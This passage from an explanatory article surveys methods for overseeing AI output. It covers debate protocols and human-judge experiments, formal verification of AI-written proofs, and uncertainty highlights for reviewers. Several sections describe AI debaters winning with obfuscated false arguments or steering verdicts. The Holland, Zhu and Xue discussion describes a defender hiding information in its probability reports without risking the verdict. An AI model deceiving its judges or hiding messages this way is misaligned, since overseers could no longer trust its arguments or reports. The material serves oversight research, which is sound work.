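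Walking step by step from the output back to an input also works, and is closer to the halving procedure. It takes about one bit for each gate in the circuit's longest chain. For a circuit with a million gates and a longest chain of 1,000, the walk takes 1,001 bits, while cross-examination takes about 23.

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues states exactly which questions a judge can settle by reading so little:

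PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

Here f is a yes-or-no question about an input of n bits, DQC(f) is its debate query complexity, and O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of log n for large n. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE, except that the solver may also use a modest amount of prepared information that depends on the input's length but not its content.

The proof has two directions. Irving and colleagues had shown that a judge with limited running time can settle any PSPACE problem through debate. That judge's work is itself a computation, so the defender can write it out and the challenger can point to one faulty step. The judge then reads only a logarithmic number of bits. Conversely, a judge who reads a·log₂(n) bits, for some constant a, can look at only about n<sup>a</sup> different places, whatever the debaters write. The debate can therefore be cut to that length, and a table of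 polynomial size can store the judge's rule. This table serves as the prepared information.

No other protocol could reduce the judge's reading much further. The verdict of a judge who reads ℓ bits can depend on at most 2<sup>ℓ</sup> positions, so any question that depends on all n bits of its input requires reading at least log₂(n) bits. Letting the judge choose what to read at random, and err up to a third of the time, lowers this minimum by at most about three bits. For an input of a million bits the minimum is about 20, which is also the figure Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for the reading needed for verification, "regardless of the computational complexity". Their general bound is somewhat higher for harder problems, at about 63 bits for the same input if the circuit has n<sup>3</sup> gates.

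### What the model leaves out

The theorem measures the reviewer's work in bits, but one bit may take a fraction of a second or an afternoon to judge. A reviewer can look up whether a gate followed its rule, but has to read and interpret a paragraph to decide whether it supports a claim, even when that is the only question left.

The judge in the model also never errs. Narrowing the case to one question makes a mistake on that question decisive, and a dishonest challenger can pick the question. Suppose a judge consistently misjudges one kind of step that makes up 0.1% of a million-step argument. A randomly chosen step would almost never be one of these, but a dishonest challenger has 1,000 of them to choose from and needs only one to defeat a correct argument. A judge's accuracy on typical questions can therefore be much higher than their accuracy in a debate.

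Many questions cannot be divided into steps that can each be checked alone. Whether a program will be easy to maintain, for example, depends on how its parts fit together, and two reasonable people may accept every smaller claim and still disagree about it. Someone also has to confirm that the smaller claims decide the larger one. With a circuit, this is known in advance because both debaters and the judge know its structure. In a report or a legal argument, the judge may have to check it each time a claim is split, which adds to the work that narrowing was meant to reduce.

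Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several of these gaps as open problems. They ask what happens when debaters have limited computing power, when the judge is an opaque system such as a language model, and when the verdict depends on human values. They also ask whether debates between real language models would show the logarithmic scaling.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

The most serious difficulty is that the challenger may not have enough computing power to find the error. In the prime-counting debate, it has to identify which half is wrong. A challenger that can rerun a computation can find the error by comparing results, but in other arguments both systems may detect that an error exists without being able to locate it.

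For example, suppose the defender claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The defender splits the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A standard test, Miller-Rabin, quickly shows that the number is not prime, so one of the claims must be false. But finding out which would mean factoring the number, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can do that efficiently. The challenger has to guess, almost certainly names a range without a factor, and so loses even though the defender's argument is false.

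Researchers use the term *obfuscated argument* for a false case spread over so many steps that no one can point to the flaw. Such arguments lower the catch rate because the challenger cannot direct the judge to the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that they arose unprompted in earlier experiments. One remedy is to require the defender to write out a complete argument that a person could check in full, such as documentation of how and why every piece of a program works. The extra writing loses much of the efficiency that splitting the problem was meant to provide.

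In *Prover-estimator debate*, which first appeared in 2025, the defender (the prover) still splits its claim into smaller ones. The challenger (the estimator) gives a probability that each is true, instead of having to find the false one. The defender then picks one of these smaller claims and states whether the challenger's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimate. The defender gains points only if it was right about the direction of the challenger's error, and gains more when the error is larger.

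Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither system knows which. The challenger gives each a 10% chance of being false. The defender probably picks a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the estimate there is off by about one point. An argument whose flaw nobody can find therefore earns the defender almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that on average a challenger can keep the defender's gains from such arguments small, but the computing power needed rises steeply with the number of smaller claims. One factor in their bound is 2<sup>3q</sup> for q claims, or about a billion for ten, so each step can split a claim into only a few parts.

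A correct argument wins only if it is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts do not add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. If a claim rests on a majority of studies and two-thirds support it, ρ is 4. If it rests on 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step can leave the conclusion entirely in doubt. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even when they are true, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. This is the safer error, but it excludes long chains of reasoning in which every step is essential, as in many proofs and programs.

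The 2025 version's definition of stability made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this by limiting the overall probability that each claim is wrong, instead of using conditional probabilities.

The three researchers who found and fixed the error later simplified the protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen. Their version appeared in October in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The defender states which smaller claims are true. If the challenger shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those claims, the defender loses. Otherwise, the challenger picks one of the claims at random for further debate. When a majority vote among the claims decides the conclusion, the challenger picks from those the defender counts as support.

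Suppose the defender says that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support a claim, when in fact no majority does. The defender must then have misreported at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support. A person who checks 11 of those papers at random has a 96% chance of finding a misreported one. If the defender claims the support of only 50 papers out of 99, a single misreported paper could overturn the majority, so the challenger can have the argument rejected as too sensitive to error.

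More levels require more debates, because at each level the challenger has only a one-in-ρ chance of continuing toward the error. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 64. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 190 debates, each ending in one question for a person. Checking every final claim would take 970,299 questions if each claim splits into 99. But asking 190 questions makes the judge's mistakes matter again. If the judge wrongly rules against an honest defender on 1% of questions, the defender will lose at least one of 190 debates about 85% of the time, so rejecting a claim after a single loss would reject most true claims.

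Li and colleagues also improve the guarantee so that it holds for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate worked only on average over many. Under their protocol, honesty is each system's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can need substantially fewer human answers if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions. Doing better would require assumptions about how people judge, which theorists have so far avoided making.

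*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) points out that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can often win with several different true arguments and may choose among them for another purpose. For example, a system defending a sound code change could always choose the true argument that makes one supplier's product look good. The paper also analyses a form of cross-examination in which the defender reports probabilities and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. By shifting its reports within that tolerance, the defender can convey information about an unrelated matter without risking the verdict, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper's partial remedy is for the challenger to look for persistent bias across several rounds, which makes more work for the judge. Showing the judge less of the transcript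 would presumably also help, which is a reason to narrow the judge's task besides saving time.

### Experiments with human judges

Several experiments have tested whether debate helps people find the right answer, and the table below compares three of them. In each, two debaters defended opposite answers, and in a comparison condition a single adviser argued for an assigned answer that was wrong about half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used both people and GPT-4 as debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5. Carro and colleagues also cite two experiments from 2022 in which debates of only one or two turns did not help people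 answer hard reading questions.

| Experiment | Help for the judge | Judgements | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Debate between people | 154 | about 50% | 84% |
| | One human adviser | 96 | about 50% | 74% |
| | Debate between AI systems | 87 | about 50% | 78% |
| | One AI adviser | 76 | about 50% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate between AI systems | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
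| | One AI adviser | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate between AI systems | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | One AI adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Michael and colleagues had judges answer hard questions about science fiction stories they could not read. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Debaters could support their claims with short quotations that the software confirmed as genuine, and the judge decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. Debates between people gave better results than a single human adviser and took less reading. They revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and took 2.7 rounds, against 4.0 with the adviser.

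GPT-4 debaters brought no such benefit. They quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and about a third of their quotations in debates were repeats. GPT-4 was also poor at defending wrong answers, so judges who dealt with a single AI adviser often noticed when it was doing so. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its weakness as a debater is little evidence about current systems. If newer models deceive as well as those human advisers did, the results from human debaters may be more relevant.

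Michael and colleagues also examined why judges of human debates went wrong, although they had only about 24 wrong verdicts to study. A verdict could have more than one cause. In 46% of them, the debater with the right answer never showed the judge important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument. A quarter came after a single round, before either side could answer the other, which is the danger of letting judges stop when they feel convinced. Requiring at least two rounds would be an easy fix.

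In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The debaters had reference sources, and judges could question the debaters over three rounds. Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. A single adviser lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% but raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%, so debate's advantage over a single adviser was not statistically significant for sceptics. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49.3% kept it.

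Each session took about 11 minutes, so the 448 debates took about 82 hours. They produced about 31 more correct verdicts than the judges' first impressions, or one for every 2.6 hours of human time. The DeepMind fact-checking study had a similar rate, about two hours per additional correct verdict, though the tasks and starting points differed. After the debates, judges were still wrong on three claims in ten.

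Carro and colleagues tested 507 people, each of whom judged one case. The often quoted rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again. The others had a single adviser, answered a different question after the debate, or discussed the case with other people or with AI systems. The questions were about technologies unfamiliar to most people, such as whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Participants started below 50% partly because the researchers balanced the groups so that about half held a false belief about the general topic.

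Of the 92 people, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. With a single adviser, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet the adviser raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than the debate did (58 to 68). This is the more worrying result for review design, because people have no reason to recheck a wrong decision if the reviewer seems confident. The evidence that debate beats a single adviser is weaker than the two before-and-after comparisons suggest. The groups started ten points apart in accuracy, and with so few people, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance.

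Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy after a debate. Among people who had read one, including those who went on to discuss it, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those whose confidence was at least 75. A designer could therefore send the less confident verdicts to a second judge. The accuracy of three-judge groups rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it when decided by majority vote, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Both methods triple the human time per case. Discussing the case after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy.

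Replacing human judges with AI would save more time, but the results are mixed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used hidden stories like those of Michael and colleagues, found human judges more accurate than AI judges under every protocol. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. They cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A designer can test this with little effort before building anything, by comparing how many known errors the challenger and the reviewers find on their own.

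None of the three experiments in the table tested reducing an argument to a single question, because the judges read whole debates. Sessions in the study by Michael and colleagues averaged about 1,000 words, and the debates that Carro and colleagues used were up to 600 words long. The judges had to follow several claims at once, remember who had answered what, and decide which side was more believable overall. Even the one-turn debate in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues was shorter but not narrowed to one disputed step. The gains in these experiments are therefore evidence that hearing an opponent helps people judge. A direct test of narrowing would show some judges only the last disputed step and others the full transcript of the same debate. It would also include challengers that deliberately pick steps people tend to misjudge.

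## Reviewing a specification or a test case instead of the code

In a debate, a challenger has to find the faulty step so that a person can judge it. But software can sometimes check every step of a mathematical proof or a proof about a program. The person then only has to decide whether the proof establishes the right claim.

In *formal verification*, someone writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what a program must do, in a language that computers can process, such as Lean, Rocq or Dafny. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a *proof checker* tests every step against fixed rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI system hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker will reject an invalid one. The reviewer can skip the proof and read only the specification and the definitions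 and assumptions it relies on.

Reviewing a specification instead of the code can save a lot of reading. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that Claude wrote in 11 days. The theorem takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages, and experts needed months to verify it.

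### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Suppose an AI system writes a function to sort a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. An empty list meets this requirement, so a function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list would pass, with a short and valid proof. Some obvious fixes to the specification would also let incorrect functions pass.

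| The specification requires | Input | A wrong output it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | [3, 1, 2] | [ ] |
| Ascending order and the same length | [3, 1, 2] | [0, 0, 0] |
| Ascending order, the same length and the same set of values | [3, 1, 3] | [1, 1, 3] |
| Ascending order, with each value appearing as often as in the input | any | none |

Assumptions can also make a proof worthless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. An AI system had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system copied both equations correctly but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A reviewer who compared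 only the equations would have missed the error.

### The 123 libraries

Anthropic and the company Theorem applied formal verification to software already in wide use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries are all in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. A *fuzz test* is a small program that passes one of these inputs to some part of a library. Fuzzing tries only a sample of the possible inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input up to a set size.

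Claude proved that the test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), there were 239 programs and the work took a few weeks. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts them at a billion. Even at the lower figure, one person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need about 90 working years. OpenNET also reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Claude patched bugs along the way, so some of the proofs apply only to the repaired code.

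The statement is short because nearly the same one is used for every library. A person still has to read the fuzz test to know what the statement means for a particular library, because the proof covers only the functions that the test calls. The property also rules out few wrong answers. For example, an image library that decoded every photograph as a black square would pass unless the test checked the picture.

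The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a program with all its library code built in. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them differently. People have to review the processor model and the proof checker carefully, but Leip notes that they can reuse that review for many proofs. They have to review the statement about each program separately.

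Leip also describes a proof that covers every run of an x86 program from start to exit. The proof assumes one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, before its own code begins. A reviewer has to decide whether each of these conditions is acceptable, even if a headline leaves them out.

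Bugs can also occur in code the proof doesn't cover. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fuzz-tested a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs.

### How often statements are wrong, and whether people notice

How often AI-written statements miss the intended meaning depends heavily on the task. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. 89.5% of its statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful. They also cite a benchmark in which AI systems wrote formal models of existing software. The models were almost always valid in form but scored only about 46% on matching the real code. One supposed model of the database etcd was essentially copied from the appendix of a research paper. Working directly on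 compiled code, as Anthropic and Theorem did, avoids the gap between model and code.

AI systems do much better on short programming problems, for which human-written specifications are often poor. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested three AI agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems with human-written specifications. With some guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 produced specifications that it judged valid for 157 problems, and the researchers inspected its assessment. The human-written specifications were arguably wrong for 80 of the 161 problems, and the benchmark's creators accepted all of these findings. An earlier automated check had flagged only 18 problems. Another 13 problems had descriptions with more than one sensible reading, so a mismatch does not always mean that the AI system made a mistake.

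Reviewers often fail to notice a wrong statement. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions (checks on a function's output) for short functions. They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

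At those rates, reading the specification would filter out few errors. If 10 of every 100 specifications were wrong, reviewers would accept about five of the wrong ones and 67 of the 90 sound ones, so the share of wrong specifications would fall only from 10% to 7% among those accepted. Reviewers would also reject about 23 sound ones. They might be even less suspicious when errors are rare than they were in the experiment, where half of the assertions were incorrect.

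One of the hardest errors to recognise was in an assertion about a function that returns the values two lists share, each listed once. The faulty assertion kept repeats from the first list. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it compared the correct answer, [1], with [1, 1] and rejected it. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

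Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more programmers to think aloud. Many of them matched each requirement in the function's description to a clause of the assertion. This works well for catching a missing requirement, but less well when every requirement seems to be there and the clauses are combined wrongly. A designer can make such errors easier to notice by giving each requirement its own clause. The programmers also tried examples that would make the assertion fail, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had.

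Explaining the assertion in English did not improve accuracy overall. When the explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 62.7% without any explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. But these explanations raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models would make fewer mistakes, but it is unclear whether the remaining mistakes would be easier to notice.

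AI systems can help screen formal statements before a person reads them. Amster (2026), in *claimcheck*, assembled 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. A third of the pairs contain rewrites that preserve the meaning, so an AI judge cannot score well just by detecting edits. The paper's method raised average recall by 8.2 to 9.8 percentage points over a single query to a model. But screening also misses errors, and Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges overlooked a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

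An AI system may also write a specification to fit the code, including its bugs. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tests for this by giving models a requirement and faulty code. A specification that follows the requirement should make verification fail. Having the AI system write the specification before it sees any code would remove this source of error.

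### Asking about one input

In a lighter method that needs no formal statement, an AI system writes several candidate programs for the same request, and software runs them on many inputs until it finds one for which their outputs differ. The person says which output is right, and the software discards the candidates that gave a different one. It then looks for an input that separates the remaining candidates.

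Suppose the request is to remove duplicates from a list, and the software tries [3, 1, 3, 2].

| What the candidate does | Output |
|---|---|
| Keeps the first copy of each value | [3, 1, 2] |
| Deletes every value that occurs more than once | [1, 2] |
| Keeps one copy of each value and sorts the result | [1, 2, 3] |

All three are reasonable interpretations of the request. Someone who wants the original order kept chooses [3, 1, 2] without having to read the code. The choice of input matters, because on [1, 1] the first and third candidates would both return [1]. If the person can answer only yes or no, the best input splits the remaining candidates in half, so three questions are enough for eight candidates.

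The method can only reveal differences between the candidates. Suppose the list contains email addresses and the user wants Ann@example.org and ann@example.org to count as the same. If every candidate treats them as different, the user is never asked about it. A wrong answer from the user can also eliminate the only correct program.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested the method with 15 programmers, using a system called TiCoder. One version of the assistant just displayed all the code suggestions. A second showed an input with an output and asked whether the output was right, and a third showed only the input and asked what the output should be. To succeed, participants had to evaluate the tests correctly and then choose code that did what the request meant. With TiCoder's questions, they were significantly more likely to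 judge the code correctly and reported significantly lower cognitive load on five NASA-TLX questions.

With so few participants, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers also ran a larger test that replaced the user with software that always answered correctly. Within five questions, the share of problems where TiCoder's top suggestion was correct rose by an average of well over 30 percentage points. Real users would gain less, since they sometimes answer wrongly. Current models also write better code on the first attempt, which leaves fewer bugs for the questions to expose, though vague requests are still just as ambiguous.

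*Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can confirm that a specification is right, so a system should obtain as many correct specifications as it can from each question it asks the user. It also describes using test cases to measure a specification's quality before any code exists. A good specification accepts correct outputs and rejects slightly altered ones.

The same test could produce questions for a reviewer. Software could delete an item from a correct output, and the first sorting specification above would still accept the result. The question for the reviewer would then be whether [1, 2] is an acceptable way to sort [3, 1, 2]. Almost anyone can answer that, including people who cannot read the specification. The software would also supply the counterexamples that programmers in the assertion study seldom looked for unless they already suspected a mistake.

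### When the specification is as hard to review as the code

Reviewing a specification saves the most time when it states a property, such as never crashing, that is far shorter than the program and applies to many programs. A complete specification of a payroll program, by contrast, would have to restate the tax rules with all their rates, thresholds and exceptions. It could easily be as long as the code, leaving the reviewer with just as much to read.

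Specifying even a small component can require many decisions. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several processes use at once. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide which property matters, such as memory safety or keeping items in order, and whether requests for memory can fail. They note that specifying seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, took experts years. With AI systems, proofs now take much less work, but someone still has to make these decisions.

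Some requirements have no useful formal version. Keles compares databases to a car's engine and user interfaces to its seats, since no mathematical formula defines what makes a seat right. He recommends that developers state which properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". A proof that the payroll program never crashes is no evidence that it pays people correctly.

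Test cases suit a payroll program, because an accountant can work out the right pay for one employee without reading any code. They work less well for a climate simulation, where nobody knows the right output in advance. They also offer little protection against serious errors that occur only on rare, untested inputs. A proof of even a narrow property covers inputs that no practical number of test cases would reach.

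## Marking the doubtful part of a case

Most AI output can't be checked with a proof or a test, so someone who reviews a translation, a medical answer or a labelled photograph has to examine it directly. Software can direct the reviewer's attention with a *cue*, such as a highlight, colour or box on the part most likely to be wrong. The rest of the case stays on the screen, but a reviewer who trusts the cues may read it less carefully and be more likely to miss errors there.

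### How software picks what to mark

The cheapest signal is a by-product of writing the text. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these probabilities into a score for each word:

uncertainty = 1 − (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>

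Here p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub> are the probabilities of the word's n tokens. If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its uncertainty is about 0.29.

A high score means the model could easily have written something else, but the alternative might differ only in phrasing. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901". The year is wrong, since she won the physics prize in 1903. But the correct word "physicist" also gets a raised score, because it was fairly hard to predict at that point. The scores for "was" and "a" carry no information about facts.

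Disagreement between repeated answers is less sensitive to phrasing. Jain and colleagues used it to score whole sentences for routing, and it also works for single claims. Zhang and colleagues had a model answer each prompt 20 more times, with some randomness. A second model then judged whether each new answer supported, contradicted or did not mention each claim in the original. A claim's score is the number of answers that contradict it divided by the number that either support or contradict it. If 12 answers support a claim, three contradict it and five do not mention it, the score is 3/15, or 0.2. The method requires generating 20 extra answers and comparing them with the original. It also cannot flag a false claim that the model repeats every time, because that claim scores zero.

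A designer can also ask the model how sure it is. In one version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the model rated 93.8% of its claims as true, so the ratings were of little use for ranking them.

Other signals need training data. Software trained on people's edits to earlier outputs can mark what a person would probably change, but its marks will include matters of taste and miss the kinds of mistake that past reviewers overlooked. An error detector learns from known errors instead. XCOMET, for example, marks likely errors in translations. Zhang and colleagues trained a small detector, SpanUQ, to predict from a language model's internal activations how much the 20 answers would disagree. It adds less than 3% to the running time, but each language model needs its own detector, and the designer needs access to the model's internals.

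To compare these signals, five people outside the research team checked 2,000 claims by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, against external references. They judged 18.6% of the claims wrong. Zhang and colleagues report error rates that imply how many of these wrong claims software would mark if it used each signal to pick out the most doubtful fifth of all the claims.

| Signal | Share of all errors that the marks cover | Share of marked claims that are wrong |
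|---|---|---|
| Trained detector (SpanUQ) | 55% | 51% |
| Token probabilities | 35% | 32% |
| Disagreement, one score per answer | 31% | 29% |
| Stated confidence, one score per answer | 29% | 27% |
| Random marks | 20% | 19% |

Marks based on token probabilities cover only about a third of the errors, and two in three of these marks are false alarms. The comparison puts disagreement and stated confidence at a disadvantage, because on those two measures every claim in an answer received the same score. Disagreement performs much better when software calculates it separately for each claim, as the counts from the same 2,000 claims show.

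| Mark claims with a disagreement score of at least | Claims marked | Errors marked | Errors left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 169 | 148 | 225 |
| 0.6 | 250 | 207 | 166 |
| 0.4 | 316 | 238 | 135 |
| 0.2 | 438 | 282 | 91 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 adds 122 marks and covers 44 more errors, so almost two-thirds of the extra marks are on correct claims. About a quarter of the errors still have no mark. Zhang and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.3 for medical or legal review and 0.7 for creative writing.

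### Coloured boxes on street scenes

The most encouraging experiment on cues used photographs. Developers of self-driving cars need large numbers of images in which a box fits tightly around each car, cyclist and pedestrian. Software usually draws the boxes and people correct them. The software's confidence score normally covers only the label, so it can be high for a car whose box is badly placed.

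In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) used a detector that also estimates its uncertainty about the position of each side of a bounding box. They calibrated the four estimates, adjusted them for the size of the box and averaged them into one number. That number set the colour of the box's border, from blue for certain to red for uncertain.

The researchers recruited 120 people online and had each of them correct 15 street scenes, for a total of 1,800 trials. Half the participants saw coloured borders and half saw plain ones. The researchers told the first group what the colours meant and asked them to pay special attention to red boxes while still checking the others.

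The measure of quality was *intersection over union*, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 100%. If a box 100 pixels wide sits five pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 95 pixels of width and together span 105, so the score is 90.5%. The mean over all boxes is the mIoU.

| | Plain borders | Coloured borders |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (mIoU) | 88.28% | 88.98% |
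| Seconds per image | 26.69 | 24.76 |
| Self-reported cognitive load, from 1 to 6 | 3.23 | 3.02 |

The detector's own boxes scored 86.9%. People improved them by about 1.4 points without colours and 2.1 points with colours, a 50% larger improvement. The extra gain of about 0.7 points is small in absolute terms, like reducing a sideways error from 6.2 pixels to 5.8 on a box 100 pixels wide.

The evidence for better quality is stronger than the evidence for speed. The gain in quality was significant in a two-tailed model, which tests for a change in either direction (p = 0.030). The 7.2% saving in time was not significant in that model (p = 0.086), so it could be due to chance. It was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in the expected direction. The difference in cognitive load was not significant either, and the researchers measured load with three questionnaire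 items instead of NASA-TLX.

The colours helped mainly on the harder images. On the easiest third, where the detector was already confident, they made no clear difference to quality or time. On the other two-thirds, people with colours were about 2.4 seconds faster per image, a significant difference in the two-tailed model. The gain in quality on these images was also still significant after the researchers adjusted for the boxes' initial quality, but the gain over all images was not (p = 0.136).

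The edit records suggest that the colours helped by shifting people's effort towards uncertain boxes rather than increasing it overall. Without colours, people mostly adjusted boxes that already fitted well and left many of the uncertain ones alone. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a box's uncertainty lowered the odds of an edit by about 36% without colours and raised them by about 33% with colours.

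These results don't cover objects that the detector missed, because the researchers scored only the objects that already had a box. Such omissions can be common. When three of the researchers relabelled the 97 images by hand, they found 430 objects that the dataset's original labels had left out, nearly all of them cars that were partly hidden, far away or cut off by the edge of the picture. Coloured borders can't flag an object that has no box, and people who are busy checking red borders might be less likely to notice such an object.

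Sessions also lasted only about 20 minutes, and people may come to rely on the colours more over a working day. Routing could cause a further problem if software sends people only the images with the highest estimated uncertainty, because its estimates are hardest to calibrate on those images.

### Highlights in text

The results for text are more mixed. Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 people eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong, and could follow links or search the web before deciding. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. Each of the others saw either one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

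| Cue | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Word shading significantly raised agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about the same amount on right and wrong answers, so accuracy did not improve. None of the differences in accuracy or time was significant.

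Marking doubts made people agree more. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest this is because word-level cues provide "local reassurance". When only a few words in an answer are red, readers may take the lack of shading elsewhere as a sign that most of the answer is sound. Some participants used the shading as a guide to what to check, while others called it visual noise.

People checked answers less when they saw a score for each step. They opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without cues, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The researchers regard this as a risk, because people seem to have used the AI's own scores in place of an independent source. But people with step scores searched more often when the AI was wrong (33.9% of questions) than when it was right (15.7%), while those without cues showed no significant difference. The step scores may therefore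 have cut mostly unnecessary searches, although this more selective searching did not lead to better answers.

The questions were hard for people without medical training, and one participant who reported checking every answer on the web still got only half of them right. The researchers also left the model's scores uncalibrated, to match what current systems would show, and better-calibrated scores might have led to better decisions.

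### Highlights that show support

A highlight can also show where an answer gets its facts. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) developed Highlighted Chain of Thought, a method in which a language model repeats the question, tags its key facts and tags the parts of the answer that use them. The software then displays the tagged phrases in matching colours.

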